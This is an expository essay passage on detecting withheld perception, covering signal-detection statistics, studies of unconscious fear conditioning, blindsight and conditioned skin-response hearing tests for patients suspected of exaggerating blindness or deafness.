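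An examiner can also make a mistake when she compares a forced-choice score with the skin response. Suppose the man picks the right interval in 13 of 20 trials. A guesser would do at least as well 13% of the time, so she concludes that he is guessing. His skin response is larger in the right interval in 15 of 20 trials, and luck would produce a score at least that high only 2% of the time. She would be wrong to conclude from this that his skin response is more sensitive than his answers, because the two scores differ by only two trials. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* finds the same flaw in research that compares brain activity with behaviour. It recommends calculating a d′ for each measure and testing whether the two differ.

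### Too many wrong answers

Now suppose that the man gets only 30 of 100 two-choice trials right. Someone who is guessing averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability of 30 or fewer is the number of ways to get 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 30 right answers, divided by all possible sequences of right and wrong:

[C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,30)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Here C(100,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 answers are right. A guesser would score this badly about once in 25,000 tests. The number of trials matters, because 6 right out of 20 is also 30%, and a guesser does that badly about 6% of the time.

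A score this low shows that the man is using information about the light, because someone who doesn't know which answer is right can't avoid it any more reliably than he can choose it. If the man had swapped his "first" and "second" answers, he would have scored 70.

The calculation assumes that the type of each trial is chosen at random, independently of the others. Under the common rule that allows no more than two trials of the same kind in a row, the right answer changes often. People who are guessing also change their answers often, because they tend to avoid repeating themselves. Their guesses can therefore match or miss the right answers in long runs by luck, which pushes the score far from 50. If the trials strictly alternate, a man who alternates his guesses scores either 0 or 100.

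To call the wrong answers deliberate, the examiner also has to assume that the man knew the right answer, understood how to give it, and chose the other one. He may have mixed up the two buttons. In a test of colour, a man with a little remaining vision might miss a brief blue flash and notice only its yellowish after-image, so "yellow" would be his honest answer. She can test for a mix-up by running the same task with two tones that he agrees he can hear. If he gets nearly all of those right, he understands the buttons. Even then, she is inferring his intention, and clinicians have also seen below-chance scores in patients they judged to have a functional loss.

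### Taboo words and swapped photographs

Psychologists were debating withheld reports and skin responses by the middle of the last century. In *Emotionality and Perceptual Defense* (1949), Elliott McGinnies showed 16 students 11 neutral words, such as "apple", and 7 charged words, such as "whore". He flashed each word too briefly to read, then lengthened the flashes until the student named it. The students needed longer flashes to name the charged words, and their skin responded more to these words even before they named them correctly. McGinnies concluded that the students had reacted to a word's meaning before they recognised it, and that some process was shielding them from recognising it.

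Davis Howes and Richard Solomon (1950) replied that the students may have recognised the words and withheld them. A student who thinks he has read an obscenity might wait for a longer flash before saying it aloud to a professor, and might well sweat in the meantime. Howes and Solomon added that the charged words were rarer in print than the neutral ones, and people need longer to recognise rare words. Rarity could explain the longer flashes but not the sweating, which embarrassment could explain. Their reply made withholding plausible but did not show that any student had done it.

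In signal detection terms, a false alarm is unusually embarrassing when the word is obscene, because the student has said an obscenity when the screen showed a word like "apple". A sensible student therefore raises his criterion for reporting obscene words. McGinnies could have reduced the problem by making the students choose between two obscene words, so that neither answer was more embarrassing than the other.

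*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people keep quiet about what they notice. In the first of two experiments, 41 participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the one they thought others had rated more beautiful. On 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they had to explain the choice. On 56% of these trials, they objected or otherwise showed that they had noticed the swap. On the rest, they often simply gave reasons, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that people do not notice the swap.

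Afterwards the experimenters revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick them out from a sheet of all the pairs. Participants identified more than four in five of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the pairs that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened when they kept quiet about a swap. Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Many of those who objected only sometimes had assumed they had pressed the wrong key. People who have just learned of a trick may exaggerate how much of it they noticed, but 30 of the 41 had mentioned the swaps before the experimenters explained them. Many participants kept silent because nobody had asked them to report a mismatch.

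### Inattentional blindness

People busy with one task often fail to report an obvious but unexpected object. In a famous film, many viewers counting basketball passes overlook a woman in a gorilla suit. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many of them have taken a "no" to "Did you notice anything unusual?" to mean that the viewer did not see the object at all.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five online experiments that tested that assumption on more than 25,000 subjects, of whom about 19,000 remained in the analyses. In the first three experiments, subjects judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a coloured line appeared with the cross for a fifth of a second, near the edge of the display. In the last two experiments, subjects counted how often moving squares bounced off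 the walls of a box, and on the third trial an extra shape crossed the box for five seconds. The experimenters then asked whether subjects had noticed anything new. Whatever the answer, they also asked about the object's side, colour or shape, and told subjects to guess if necessary.

Each person could do only one such trial, because after the question they would look out for surprises. Nartker and colleagues therefore pooled everyone's answers and calculated d′ as if they came from a single observer.

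| Experiment | People analysed | Unexpected object | Said "no" when it appeared | d′ among those who said "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 | Red line | 28.6% | Side 0.51 |
| 2 | 1,261 | Red or blue line | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 |
| 3 | 5,296 | Red line | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (204 most confident only) |
| 4 | 1,278 | Black or white moving shape | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 |
| 5 | 10,830 | Orange or green moving shape | 29.0% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 |

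All these values are significantly above zero except the two for the side of the moving shapes. In the first experiment, 107 people said they had noticed nothing, and 68 of them (63.6%) then chose the correct side. Percentages can mislead when people prefer one answer. In the second experiment, 78% of the participants who saw no line at all guessed that it had been blue, so an observer who knew nothing would often have been right about a blue line. Calculating d′ corrects for that preference. In the fourth experiment, the colour score is probably too high, because people tended to guess the colour they had not been following, which was also the colour they were more likely to miss.

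Experiments 2, 4 and 5 included people for whom no extra object appeared, so Nartker and colleagues could calculate c for the question about noticing. It was positive each time, at 0.31, 0.85 and 0.45. In experiment 5, 71% said "yes" when there was an extra object and 7% when there was none. They suggest that people say "no" because they are unsure, because they doubt they could describe the object, or because they fear the experimenter will think they neglected the counting.

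The effects in the largest experiment are small. For an observer with no preference between the answers, a d′ of 0.12 means about 52% correct and a d′ of 0.23 about 55%. One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with Nartker and colleagues' article, estimated how many people in the first experiment had real information about the line. If 39 of the 107 people guessed the wrong side, about 39 others must have guessed the right side by luck, which leaves 29 with real information. Counting those 29 as having noticed the line lowers the rate of inattentional blindness only from 28.6% to 20.9%. Nartker and colleagues reply that the reviewer treats each person as either seeing the line or blind to it, whereas they think awareness comes in degrees. The 68 right answers fit either view, because 107 people with a little information each could also have produced them.

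In the third experiment, 204 people were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, yet as a group they did better than chance about the side. Caution is a poor explanation for this. The same reviewer noticed that 18 of them went on to say they were also highly confident about the side, which suggests careless reading, and that 14 of the 18 were right. The reviewer thought that removing those 14 would bring the group down to chance, but that would discard the subgroup's right answers and keep its four wrong ones. A d′ of 0.34 corresponds to roughly 121 right answers out of 204, so dropping all 18 people would leave about 107 out of 186, or 58%, which is only just distinguishable from guessing. The 601 people moderately confident of their "no" did not score significantly above chance. The result for the most confident group needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

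Another reviewer asked whether the right answers might come from unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues accept that they might. They argue that when someone can answer a direct question about an object's colour or shape, researchers should presume he was conscious of it unless they have a reason to think otherwise. They call this conclusion tentative.

That reviewer also objected that many earlier researchers had asked several follow-up questions and still found people who noticed nothing. Nartker and colleagues answer that most of those follow-ups were also yes/no questions, and that someone who has just said "no" may keep saying it to avoid contradicting himself. If volunteers with nothing at stake may do that, an examiner who keeps asking a disability claimant whether he is sure will learn very little from the claimant's repeated "no".

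## Whether the body responds to stimuli people do not perceive

The examiner could rely on her recording if people never sweated in response to a signal they had not perceived. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether people do. Some report conditioned responses to words, faces and tones that volunteers did not notice or could not identify. Others think the volunteers briefly perceived the stimuli without mentioning it, or that the experiments were faulty.

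### Missing the light and missing the rule

Åsli and Flaten point out that "awareness" can mean awareness of the stimulus or awareness of the contingency, which is knowing that a given stimulus predicts the shock. A student busy with mental arithmetic may see every blue and yellow flash but never work out that only blue is followed by a shock, so she is aware of the stimuli but not of the contingency. Someone else may know the rule because the examiner told him, and still miss a particular flash.

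People who claim to be blind are claiming to be unaware of the stimulus itself. Many experiments that psychologists cite on unconscious conditioning instead used stimuli that everyone could perceive, and tested only whether people had worked out what the stimuli predicted. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* (Mertens and Engelhard, 2020) covers both kinds of experiment, and lists the design and conclusion of 41 studies published after 1970.

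Of the 41 studies on their list, 35 measured skin conductance. In 18 of these, people could plainly perceive the stimuli, and the researchers looked at those who had missed the rule. In 1973, for example, Michael Dawson and Michael Biferno played people tones of 800 and 1,200 hertz and had them rate how strongly they expected a shock. Ten of the 14 people who had received no hint about the rule counted as unaware, and their skin responses showed no conditioning. Only one of the 18 studies reports conditioned skin responses in people who missed the rule, and only among the seven who were young adults.

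In the other 17 studies, the experimenters made the stimuli hard to perceive or to tell apart. Thirteen report conditioned skin responses, at least under some conditions. This is surprising because a man who cannot see the blue light cannot know that it signals a shock, so he should find the learning at least as hard as the distracted student does. Perhaps the stimuli were easier to perceive than the experimenters believed. The pattern could also reflect differences between laboratories, since Dawson took part in more than half of the 18 studies with plain stimuli.

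### Shocked syllables and shocked cities

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Autonomic Discrimination Without Awareness* (1951), Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary taught nine volunteers to expect a shock after five of ten nonsense syllables. They showed the syllables clearly during this training, then flashed them too briefly for reliable reading. After each flash, volunteers waited a few seconds before naming the syllable, so that the skin response came before the answer. When they named the wrong one, their skin still responded more to syllables that had come with shock. Lazarus and McCleary called this "subception", meaning that the body discriminates between stimuli that the person cannot consciously tell apart.

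One measure of awareness is whether a volunteer names the right syllable out of ten. Peter Bricker and Alphonse Chapanis (1953) let people who had misread a syllable keep guessing, and found that they reached the right one sooner than expected by chance. People could therefore have seen something useful even when their first guess was wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a volunteer catches a few letters, which leave him with two candidates, the right syllable and one of the other nine. He picks one at random and is wrong half the time. If the syllable on the screen is a shocked one, the other candidate is also shocked in 4 cases out of 9. He then has every reason to expect a shock. In the remaining 5 cases he should put the chance of a shock at one half. On average he expects a shock with a probability of

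4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 1/2 ≈ 0.72

If the syllable on the screen is safe, the same reasoning gives 0.28. These figures hold whether he then names the right candidate or the wrong one. So on the trials he gets wrong, he should sweat more at shocked syllables, for reasons he could explain.

Charles Eriksen (1956) added a statistical objection in *Subception*. The spoken answer and the skin response are both imperfect signs of what a person perceived, and they go wrong for different reasons, such as a slip of the tongue or a spontaneous rise in sweating. The skin response will therefore be right on some of the trials where the answer was wrong, just as the answer will be right on many of the trials where the skin response was wrong. So a correct skin response alongside a wrong answer does not by itself show that the body responded to a stimulus the person did not perceive.

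Raymond Corteen and Barry Wood (1972) hid the stimulus by drawing attention away from it. They paired the names of a few cities with shocks. The volunteers then repeated aloud a passage of prose playing in one ear, while the other ear heard a list of words that included the cities paired with shocks, some new cities and ordinary nouns. The volunteers' bodies responded more often to both kinds of city than to the nouns, although the volunteers said afterwards that they had not noticed any cities. The response to new cities suggests that they had registered what the words meant as well as how they sounded.

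Kerry Wardlaw and Neal Kroll (1976) followed the same procedure and did not find the effect. Dawson and Anne Schell (1982) investigated why such results are inconsistent. Attention can shift briefly to the other ear, and a volunteer questioned at the end of the session may have forgotten what he heard there. They therefore looked for signs of a shift at each critical word, such as a stumble in repeating the prose. Most of the skin responses to words previously paired with shock occurred alongside such signs. When Dawson and Schell excluded those trials, an effect remained only for volunteers who heard the ignored words in the left ear. Brief shifts of attention would explain most of the original finding. The left-ear result is harder to explain this way, unless some shifts did not disrupt the volunteers' repetition of the prose.

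### Pictures behind a mask

Since the 1990s, most experimenters have used backward masking, in which they show a picture for a few hundredths of a second and immediately replace it with another, the mask. People often report seeing only the mask.

*Pavlovian Conditioning to Social Stimuli* describes two experiments that come close to the version of the examiner's test in which she trains openly and probes during the denial. Participants first saw a particular angry face, without a mask, paired with shocks. When the face later appeared behind a mask, they did not rate it as familiar, but their skin responded more to it than to angry faces that had never been paired with shock. In the second experiment, they rated how strongly they expected a shock. Their ratings differed between the faces much more without the mask than with it, whereas their skin responses differed about equally in both conditions.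 This is good evidence that a mask can weaken what people report more than it weakens their skin responses, but weaker evidence that they saw nothing, because someone who glimpses a particular angry face may feel uneasy about it without finding it familiar.

Other experimenters masked the faces during the learning as well. In a 1994 experiment by Francisco Esteves and colleagues, 20 volunteers received shocks after a masked angry face and none after a masked happy one, and their skin came to respond more to the angry face. According to Mertens and Engelhard's list, however, the researchers tested whether people could see through the mask only in a pilot study with other participants, and a mask that hides a 30-millisecond picture from one person may not hide it from another. Later experiments from the same group found the effect with pictures of snakes and spiders but not with flowers and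 mushrooms. Arne Öhman, who led this work, took this as a sign that evolution has prepared the brain to learn about ancient dangers unconsciously. If he were right, an examiner using a coloured light would have little reason to worry about unconscious learning, because the light does not resemble an ancient danger.

Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues (2014), in *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, showed 30 participants pictures of snakes and wallabies. Half received shocks with the snakes and half with the wallabies. In the first and third of four blocks, everyone saw the pictures clearly. In the second and fourth, one eye was shown the picture and the other a patch of coloured noise, and the two images switched eyes every quarter of a second for six seconds, so that many people saw only the noise. The shocks continued in all four blocks. Skin responses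 were larger to the animal paired with shock in both the clear and the masked blocks, and conditioning worked as well with wallabies as with snakes.

Eighteen participants said afterwards that they had seen only the noise, but their skin responses in the masked blocks still differed (p = 0.029). Lipp and colleagues then showed everyone 40 more masked pictures and asked each time whether it was a snake. As a group, the 18 could tell the animals apart slightly better than chance, with an average d′ of 0.30, significantly above zero. An unbiased observer with that sensitivity would be right about 56% of the time. The 18 also knew the rule from the first block, so they could have known what to expect from even a vague hint of a snake.

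Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli*, object that when blocks of clearly visible trials come before masked ones, conscious learning can carry over into the masked trials. They kept their stimuli invisible from the start. Each was a pattern of coloured stripes, tilted left or right, whose colours swapped so fast that it looked like a plain patch. In the experiment with broad stripes, the 28 participants named the tilt correctly 48% of the time when forced to choose, and they expected a shock equally after both patterns. But their skin responded more to the tilt that brought the shock. The difference averaged 0.57 of the standard deviation between people, appeared within a few trials and disappeared as soon as the shocks stopped. With narrow stripes, another 28 participants showed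 a difference of only 0.21, which was not significant.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unconscious learning depends on coarse detail, which they think reaches the brain's threat system by a fast route below the cortex. But if the scores in both groups were about equally precise, a direct comparison between broad and narrow stripes gives a p of about 0.18, which is weak evidence of a difference. A further experiment measured the pupils of 17 people viewing the broad stripes. Pupil size did not differ between the two tilts over all trials, but it did for about a second during the first eight. The broad-stripe result is among the cleanest in this literature, but the response is small and fades quickly.

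Balderston, Schultz and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness*, used the examiner's other version, in which the pairing is hidden and the test is open. They showed each participant 120 masked neutral faces, half of them followed by a shock. Expectancy ratings did not differ between the shocked and the safe face. Later they showed the faces unmasked, for eight seconds at a time. Skin responses did not differ on the first showing, and the examiner would have to report that result. After further shocks, participants who had seen ordinary faces differentiated more between the two old faces than between two new ones. This effect came from only eight people and was barely significant. For one of the two tests behind it, t = 2.25 with eight people gives a p of about 0.06, not the 0.045 in the article.

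Masking works best when the experimenter adjusts it for each person. Núñez and de Vicente (2004), in *Unconscious Learning. Conditioning to Subliminal Visual Stimuli*, spent up to two hours doing this. They flashed a word or a blank card for 10 milliseconds, followed by a mask of Xs and Os, and varied the gap between the two until the volunteer could no longer tell word from blank. They then paired one of two words, the Spanish for "magnesium" and "loquaciousness", with shocks. By their criterion, half of the people who could not detect the words acquired a conditioned skin response, compared with 58% of those who could read them and only 11% of those who could tell that a word was there but not which one. If perceiving more helped, this last group should have fallen between the other two. Núñez and de Vicente cite work in which conscious processing seemed to inhibit unconscious effects,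 which might explain the low rate, but with about 18 people in a group, it might also be due to chance.

### Faint tones and similar stripes

Another approach is to keep the stimulus close to the person's threshold. In a 2003 experiment by David Knight and colleagues, 11 people listened for tones of 700 and 1,300 hertz. One tone predicted a 100-decibel burst of white noise, used instead of a shock. The experimenters kept adjusting the volume of the tones according to what each person reported hearing, so everyone heard some tones and missed others. On trials when people reported hearing nothing, their skin responses still differed between the two tones, but their ratings of how likely the noise was did not.

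This experiment measured both kinds of awareness during learning, before anyone had time to forget. Its weak point is that it relies on what listeners report. The adjustment keeps the tones reported as missed just below the level at which that person is willing to say "I heard it", so a cautious listener will hear many of them faintly. The experiment also has the selection problem that Eriksen described, because the experimenters sorted the trials by the listener's answer and then examined the skin response.

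If faint perception produces such effects, people who perceive more of the hidden stimulus should also respond more. Brian Cornwell and colleagues (2007) tested this with 28 people. They showed coloured "+" and "×" signs, hidden by the images in the two eyes, and paired one sign with shock. They measured how well each person could tell the hidden signs apart and used that score to predict the skin response, instead of dividing people into aware and unaware. The better people discriminated, the larger their conditioned response. Lipp and colleagues found no such relation. Neither study had many participants, and a noisy test of discrimination is more likely to hide a relation than to create one.

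Douglas Schultz and Fred Helmstetter (2010) showed participants striped patterns that were easy to see but hard to tell apart. While each pattern was on the screen, participants rated how strongly they expected a shock, from 0 to 100. Their ratings did not differ between the CS+ and the CS−, but their skin responses did. The experiment therefore measured awareness of the contingency in people who saw both stimuli but could not tell which was which.

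Much depends on how unawareness is defined. Schultz and Helmstetter required ratings above 75 for the CS+ and below 25 for the CS− to count someone as aware, so a participant who consistently rated the CS+ 70 and the CS− 30 would have counted as unaware. With a cutoff of 50 for both, only 4 of the 10 people in the difficult condition remained unaware. Their skin responses did not differ significantly from those of the other six, but a comparison between such small groups could hardly have reached significance.

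Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, repeated the experiment with more people and added a measure of startle. Sixteen students saw patterns that were easy to tell apart and 18 saw the difficult ones. Skin responses differed between CS+ and CS− in the easy condition (p = 0.032) but showed no sign of differing in the difficult one. Startle blinks did differ between CS+ and CS− in the difficult condition (p = 0.043). Sevenster and colleagues conclude that conditioned sweating requires conscious discrimination but conditioned startle does not.

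The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. The difference in skin response between the two conditions was not significant (p = 0.094). In the easy condition, where everyone knew which pattern brought the shock, blinks did not differ significantly between the patterns over the whole session. It would be surprising if people acquired a stronger fear of a pattern because they could not recognise it. Sevenster and colleagues point out that an effect appeared early in the easy condition and then faded, perhaps because people quickly lose interest in plain patterns.

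They also found signs that participants used the order of trials to predict the shock. Each block contained one CS+ and one CS− in random order, so the second pattern was always the other kind, but the next block could start with either. On average, the next pattern was the other kind about three times in four. In the difficult condition, ratings were higher for the CS+ when it followed a CS−. When the same kind of pattern came twice in a row, ratings were higher for the CS−, which is the mistake to expect from someone following the order. An earlier repetition of Schultz and Helmstetter's experiment, by Kimberly Singh and colleagues (2013), found the same reversal in skin responses.

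People could also use the order of Lipp and colleagues' pictures to predict the next animal somewhat better than chance. Each block had four snakes and four wallabies in shuffled order, so the next animal was of the other kind 57% of the time, and people could tell from the shocks which kind had just appeared.

### A man without a visual cortex

The people in all these experiments had normal eyes and brains, so the experimenters had to degrade the stimulus to keep them from perceiving it. Damage to the visual cortex can leave someone unable to see even a large, bright and long-lasting stimulus. Some of these patients have what neurologists call blindsight, meaning that they can still point to a light or name its colour when forced to guess, although they insist that they see nothing.

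*Affective blindsight* (Hamm, Weike and colleagues, 2003) describes a 65-year-old man who had no working visual cortex on either side after two strokes a year apart. He did not react when the lights came on in a dark room, and flashes from a pair of goggles evoked no measurable response at the back of his head. He also had Anton syndrome, in which a blind patient does not recognise that he is blind, but he said no when asked whether he had seen any of the study's slides.

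They showed him a large line drawing of an aeroplane for six seconds, 12 times, with a shock at the end of each showing. They used bursts of noise to startle him and measured how strongly he blinked. His blinks were 162% stronger while the aeroplane was on the screen than when the screen was empty, compared with a 22% increase in 31 sighted students. Afterwards he said that he had seen no pictures and did not know when the shocks came. The slide projector was in another room and the laboratory was soundproofed, so he is unlikely to have been reacting to the projector's click.

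This is the most persuasive case of registration without awareness in the literature, because the man had no visual cortex, so caution or politeness cannot explain why he said he saw nothing. The examiner can draw only limited conclusions from it, because his startle did not distinguish the aeroplane from other pictures, so he had no differential response in the examiner's sense. In the final phase, after the shocks had stopped, his startle was at least as strong during a drawing of another aeroplane or of a bed, neither of which had ever come with a shock. Hamm and colleagues suggest that his brain registered only gross features, such as a change in brightness.

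His skin conductance hardly responded to the picture of the aeroplane, rising by an average of 0.03 microsiemens during training, compared with 0.26 after the shocks. If Hamm and colleagues had measured only skin conductance, they would have concluded that the picture had no effect on him.

A missing skin response can mislead in sighted people as well. In *Not seeing or feeling is still believing*, 20 people learned that some cues signalled more pain and others less. Their skin responses differed between the cues during training but not in the test that followed, whether the cues were clearly visible or too brief to see.

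### How choosing "unaware" people creates an effect

Most of these experimenters tested everyone's awareness, kept the people who seemed to have none, and checked whether those people still showed a conditioned response. Mertens and Engelhard, following the psychologist David Shanks, explain why selecting people this way can produce the effect the experiments are supposed to test for.

Suppose that, of 100 participants, 50 see nothing of the hidden stimulus and guess right half the time, while the other 50 see a little and are right 65% of the time. Only those who see a little develop a conditioned response, averaging 0.10 microsiemens, so none of the learning is unconscious.

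The experimenter gives everyone 20 forced choices and classifies people as unaware if they get 12 or fewer right. Of the fifty who see nothing, about 43 score that low. Of the fifty who see a little, about 20 do too, by bad luck. The "unaware" group therefore has 63 members, and nearly a third of them can see something. Their average conditioned response is 20/63 × 0.10, or about 0.03 microsiemens. With enough people, this average will be significantly above zero.

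The 63 people average 49.5% correct, about what guessing would produce, because the filter removed everyone with a high score, including lucky guessers, and kept people who could see but were unlucky. The experimenter will therefore find nothing suspicious in the awareness scores. If the same 63 took the test again, their luck would even out and they would average about 55%. This is regression to the mean, in which people chosen for an extreme score on one noisy measure will be less extreme on the next, which here is the skin response.

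A second, independent awareness test protects against the error, because the experimenter can select people by one test and look at their scores on the other. Longer tests also help. Chen and colleagues included only people who performed at chance, and in their pupil experiment they retested them afterwards. The 17 people who were shown broad stripes scored 53% both times, which isn't significantly above chance. It's therefore unlikely that many of them perceived the stripes, though a few may have.

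Selecting trials, the practice that Schmidt objects to, has the same effect as selecting people.

### What the experiments add up to

Taken at face value, the published studies support conditioning without awareness. In 25 of the 41 studies that Mertens and Engelhard reviewed, the researchers concluded that it occurs, at least under some conditions. Thirty of the 41 reported enough statistics to be combined, and their average effect was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.62). This effect is the mean difference between responses to the CS+ and CS−, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences are normally distributed, 69% of people would respond more to the CS+ than to the CS−, compared with 50% by chance.

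Several things suggest that this estimate is too high. Mertens and Engelhard used the bodily measure that each study's researchers had found most sensitive, which favours large effects. The samples were small, with a median of 18 people who counted as unaware. The smaller studies also reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Using a standard method to correct for an estimated ten missing studies lowers the average to 0.33, or 63% of people.

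Even the corrected figure may be too high, judging by the p-values. If there were no effect, significant p-values would be as likely to fall below 0.025 as between 0.025 and 0.05, whereas with a real effect most would fall well below 0.025. Of the 20 significant results, 9 had p-values below 0.025 and 11 had p-values above it. This distribution was significantly flatter than expected even if the studies had only a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect.

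Mertens and Engelhard also checked each of the 41 studies for four faults. Seventeen used weak masking, 20 tested awareness poorly, and 15 had results that varied between measures or conditions in a way that suggests selective analysis. Thirty-eight had not ruled out that people predicted the shock from the order of trials. Studies that avoided more of these faults were less likely to report conditioning without awareness (p = 0.024). Mertens and Engelhard found no stimulus, procedure or bodily measure that made the effect reliable, and concluded that there is no convincing evidence for it in humans.

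Their review also has faults, most of which they acknowledge. They did not register their plan in advance, and they added the quality scores late, when the first rater already knew what each study had found. Two raters agreed only moderately about masking and selective analysis. They left eleven studies out of the average because of missing statistics. Even without convincing evidence, there could be a small effect that poor experiments have measured badly, and Chen and colleagues' later result could be an example.

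For the examiner, the review's main limitation is its scope. Mertens and Engelhard examined whether people can learn, without knowing it, that a stimulus brings shock. They excluded patients and experiments in which people first learned the link with stimuli they could perceive and were shown hidden stimuli only afterwards. Their conclusion therefore does not cover the results with masked angry faces in *Pavlovian Conditioning to Social Stimuli* or those from the man without a visual cortex.

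### The man who sweats and says "no"

The review applies to the man who says an accident blinded him, because he had to learn the link between blue and the shock while he claimed to see nothing. If his skin responds more to blue, he has probably done what healthy volunteers do reliably only when they notice the stimulus and work out the rule. The inference is weaker for someone who learned the rule openly, such as a volunteer under hypnosis. He only has to detect the blue light while denying that he sees it, and a signal too faint to report may be enough to trigger a response he has already learned.

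The strength of the response also matters. Nearly all the unconscious effects are small group averages, and several faded within minutes. Suppose that registration without awareness raised the chance of blue producing the man's largest response in a block from 20% to 30%. Blue would then produce the largest response in at least five of six blocks about 1% of the time. If he saw the lights and the chance per block were 60%, this would happen 23% of the time, and at 80% it would happen 66% of the time. A strong, repeated difference is therefore much easier to explain if he had some experience of the light. However, the 30% is a guess based on healthy people, and the right figure for a patient with a brain injury or functional blindness is unknown.

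The choice of measure also affects the inference. If Sevenster and colleagues are right, startle can reflect learning that a person is unaware of, while sweating follows what the person consciously expects. This fits the case of the man without a visual cortex, who startled at pictures but hardly sweated. A difference in sweating between blue and yellow would then be better evidence of experience than a difference in blinking. However, the meta-analysis found no advantage for startle in detecting learning without awareness, so this difference between the measures is only a possibility.

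These findings do not show that the man is lying. The volunteers who misread syllables, missed faint tones or saw only coloured noise had no reason to lie, and many probably perceived more than they reported. He too may have had an impression that he would not call seeing.

The examiner can at least avoid selecting trials. She should score every flash, including any to which the man says "maybe", and not only those he denied seeing outright. She should also add forced choices about the colour, over enough trials that a run of wrong answers by chance is not mistaken for blindness.

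## Testing patients who report deafness or blindness

Many patients in hearing clinics report partial rather than total hearing loss, so audiologists adapted the conditioned skin response to measure how much a patient hears. They compare the faintest tone that makes the patient sweat with the faintest tone he reports hearing.

### Lowering the tone

Suppose a factory worker says that an explosion damaged his hearing. An audiologist plays him tones of one pitch through earphones and asks him to press a button whenever he hears one. He presses it only when the tone is 70 decibels or louder. On the scale audiologists use, 0 decibels is about the faintest tone that young adults with healthy ears can hear, and every extra 10 decibels multiplies the power of the sound by ten.

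She then plays a tone at 90 decibels, which he agrees he can hear, and follows it with a shock on some trials. Once the tone makes him sweat without the shock, she lowers it by 5 decibels at a time. She still gives an occasional shock to keep the response from wearing off, but she scores only the tones without one. If his skin responds at 30 decibels but not at 25, his skin-response threshold is 30. That is 40 decibels below the faintest tone he reports hearing, so his body is responding to a tone with one ten-thousandth of that tone's power.

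In the more direct version of the test, the examiner conditions an autonomic response to tones the patient admits hearing, then checks for that response at levels he denies hearing. This version can't be used with someone who claims to be totally deaf, because he doesn't admit to hearing any tone.

Chaney (1960), in *An investigation of the effects of meprobamate on auditory threshold*, used this procedure on 28 male students with normal hearing to test whether a tranquilliser changed their thresholds. He raised the shock until it produced a skin response, and counted a student as conditioned after three responses in a row to the tone alone. He then made the tone quieter and defined the threshold as the lowest level that produced three responses, counting only those that came one to four seconds after the tone.

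Chaney failed to condition one of the 28 and gave up after about 45 minutes. He thought that even the strongest shock his machine could give was too weak for this student. That is a failure rate of under 4%, but with so few people the true rate could be as high as 18%.

Thresholds averaged −2.0 decibels by the ordinary test and 0.5 by the skin response. Chaney reports that the two tests did not differ significantly. But by his own error figures, a gap of 2.4 decibels is about four times its standard error, so the skin response probably did require a slightly louder tone. The gap is still smaller than one 5-decibel step and would not matter in a dispute over 40 decibels. Chaney knew that all the students heard normally, which could have influenced how he read the tracings.

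The three-response rule is easy to meet by chance unless the audiologist limits the number of attempts. If spontaneous rises fall within the scoring window 20% of the time, three attempts in a row will show a response by chance less than 1% of the time, but at least three of ten attempts will do so about 32% of the time. Because the procedure has no CS−, she should also score periods of silence as if a tone had been played, and accept a level only if tones produce clearly more responses than silence does.

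### From children to veterans

Chaney credits John Bordley, William Hardy and Curt Richter with the first use of the skin response to test hearing, in 1948. Bordley and Hardy followed with a longer report on children in 1949. Early diagnosis matters because doctors who miss a hearing loss may treat a deaf child as mentally disabled.

In 1951 Hardy and Bordley compared the skin response with ordinary hearing tests in 59 children aged 4 to 18. The thresholds from the two methods agreed within 5 decibels in 73% of cases at 2,000 hertz, but in only 43% at 4,000 hertz. Hardy and Bordley considered the method reliable enough for infants. Others had less success with young children. Barr tested 324 children under seven, and the method failed in about half of those under two and a half. Statten and Wishart could condition only half of the children they tested, and judged just 12% of the tests on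 that half fully successful. Chaney quotes them as condemning "with all our might" the indiscriminate distribution of the equipment. O'Neill, Oyer and Hillis found no child among 50 for whom the skin response worked after games with sounds had failed.

By 1960, Chaney described the method mainly as a check on other results when audiologists suspected functional hearing loss or malingering. *A Critique of the Stenger Test* recounts that the problem became prominent in the 1950s and 1960s, when American veterans claimed compensation for damaged hearing and some exaggerated their losses to receive more. Joseph Chaiklin and Ira Ventry studied functional hearing loss in patients whom doctors had referred to a Veterans Administration hospital.

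They also studied the skin test's repeatability with L. S. Barrett in *Reliability of conditioned GSR pure-tone audiometry with adult males* (1961). "GSR" stands for galvanic skin response, the older name for the SCR. Repeatability matters in a compensation case because a threshold that moves by 30 decibels between visits cannot show that a man exaggerated his hearing loss by 30 decibels. But a repeatable result can still be wrong. If a man can hear a tone at 20 decibels but sweats only when it reaches 35, the test may give 35 every time.

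### Recording the brain instead

The skin test requires the patient to learn to associate sounds with shocks, tolerate the shocks and stay calm through a long session. Audiologists replaced it with measurements that require none of these, mainly evoked potentials, the small electrical changes that a sound produces in the ear, auditory nerve and brain.

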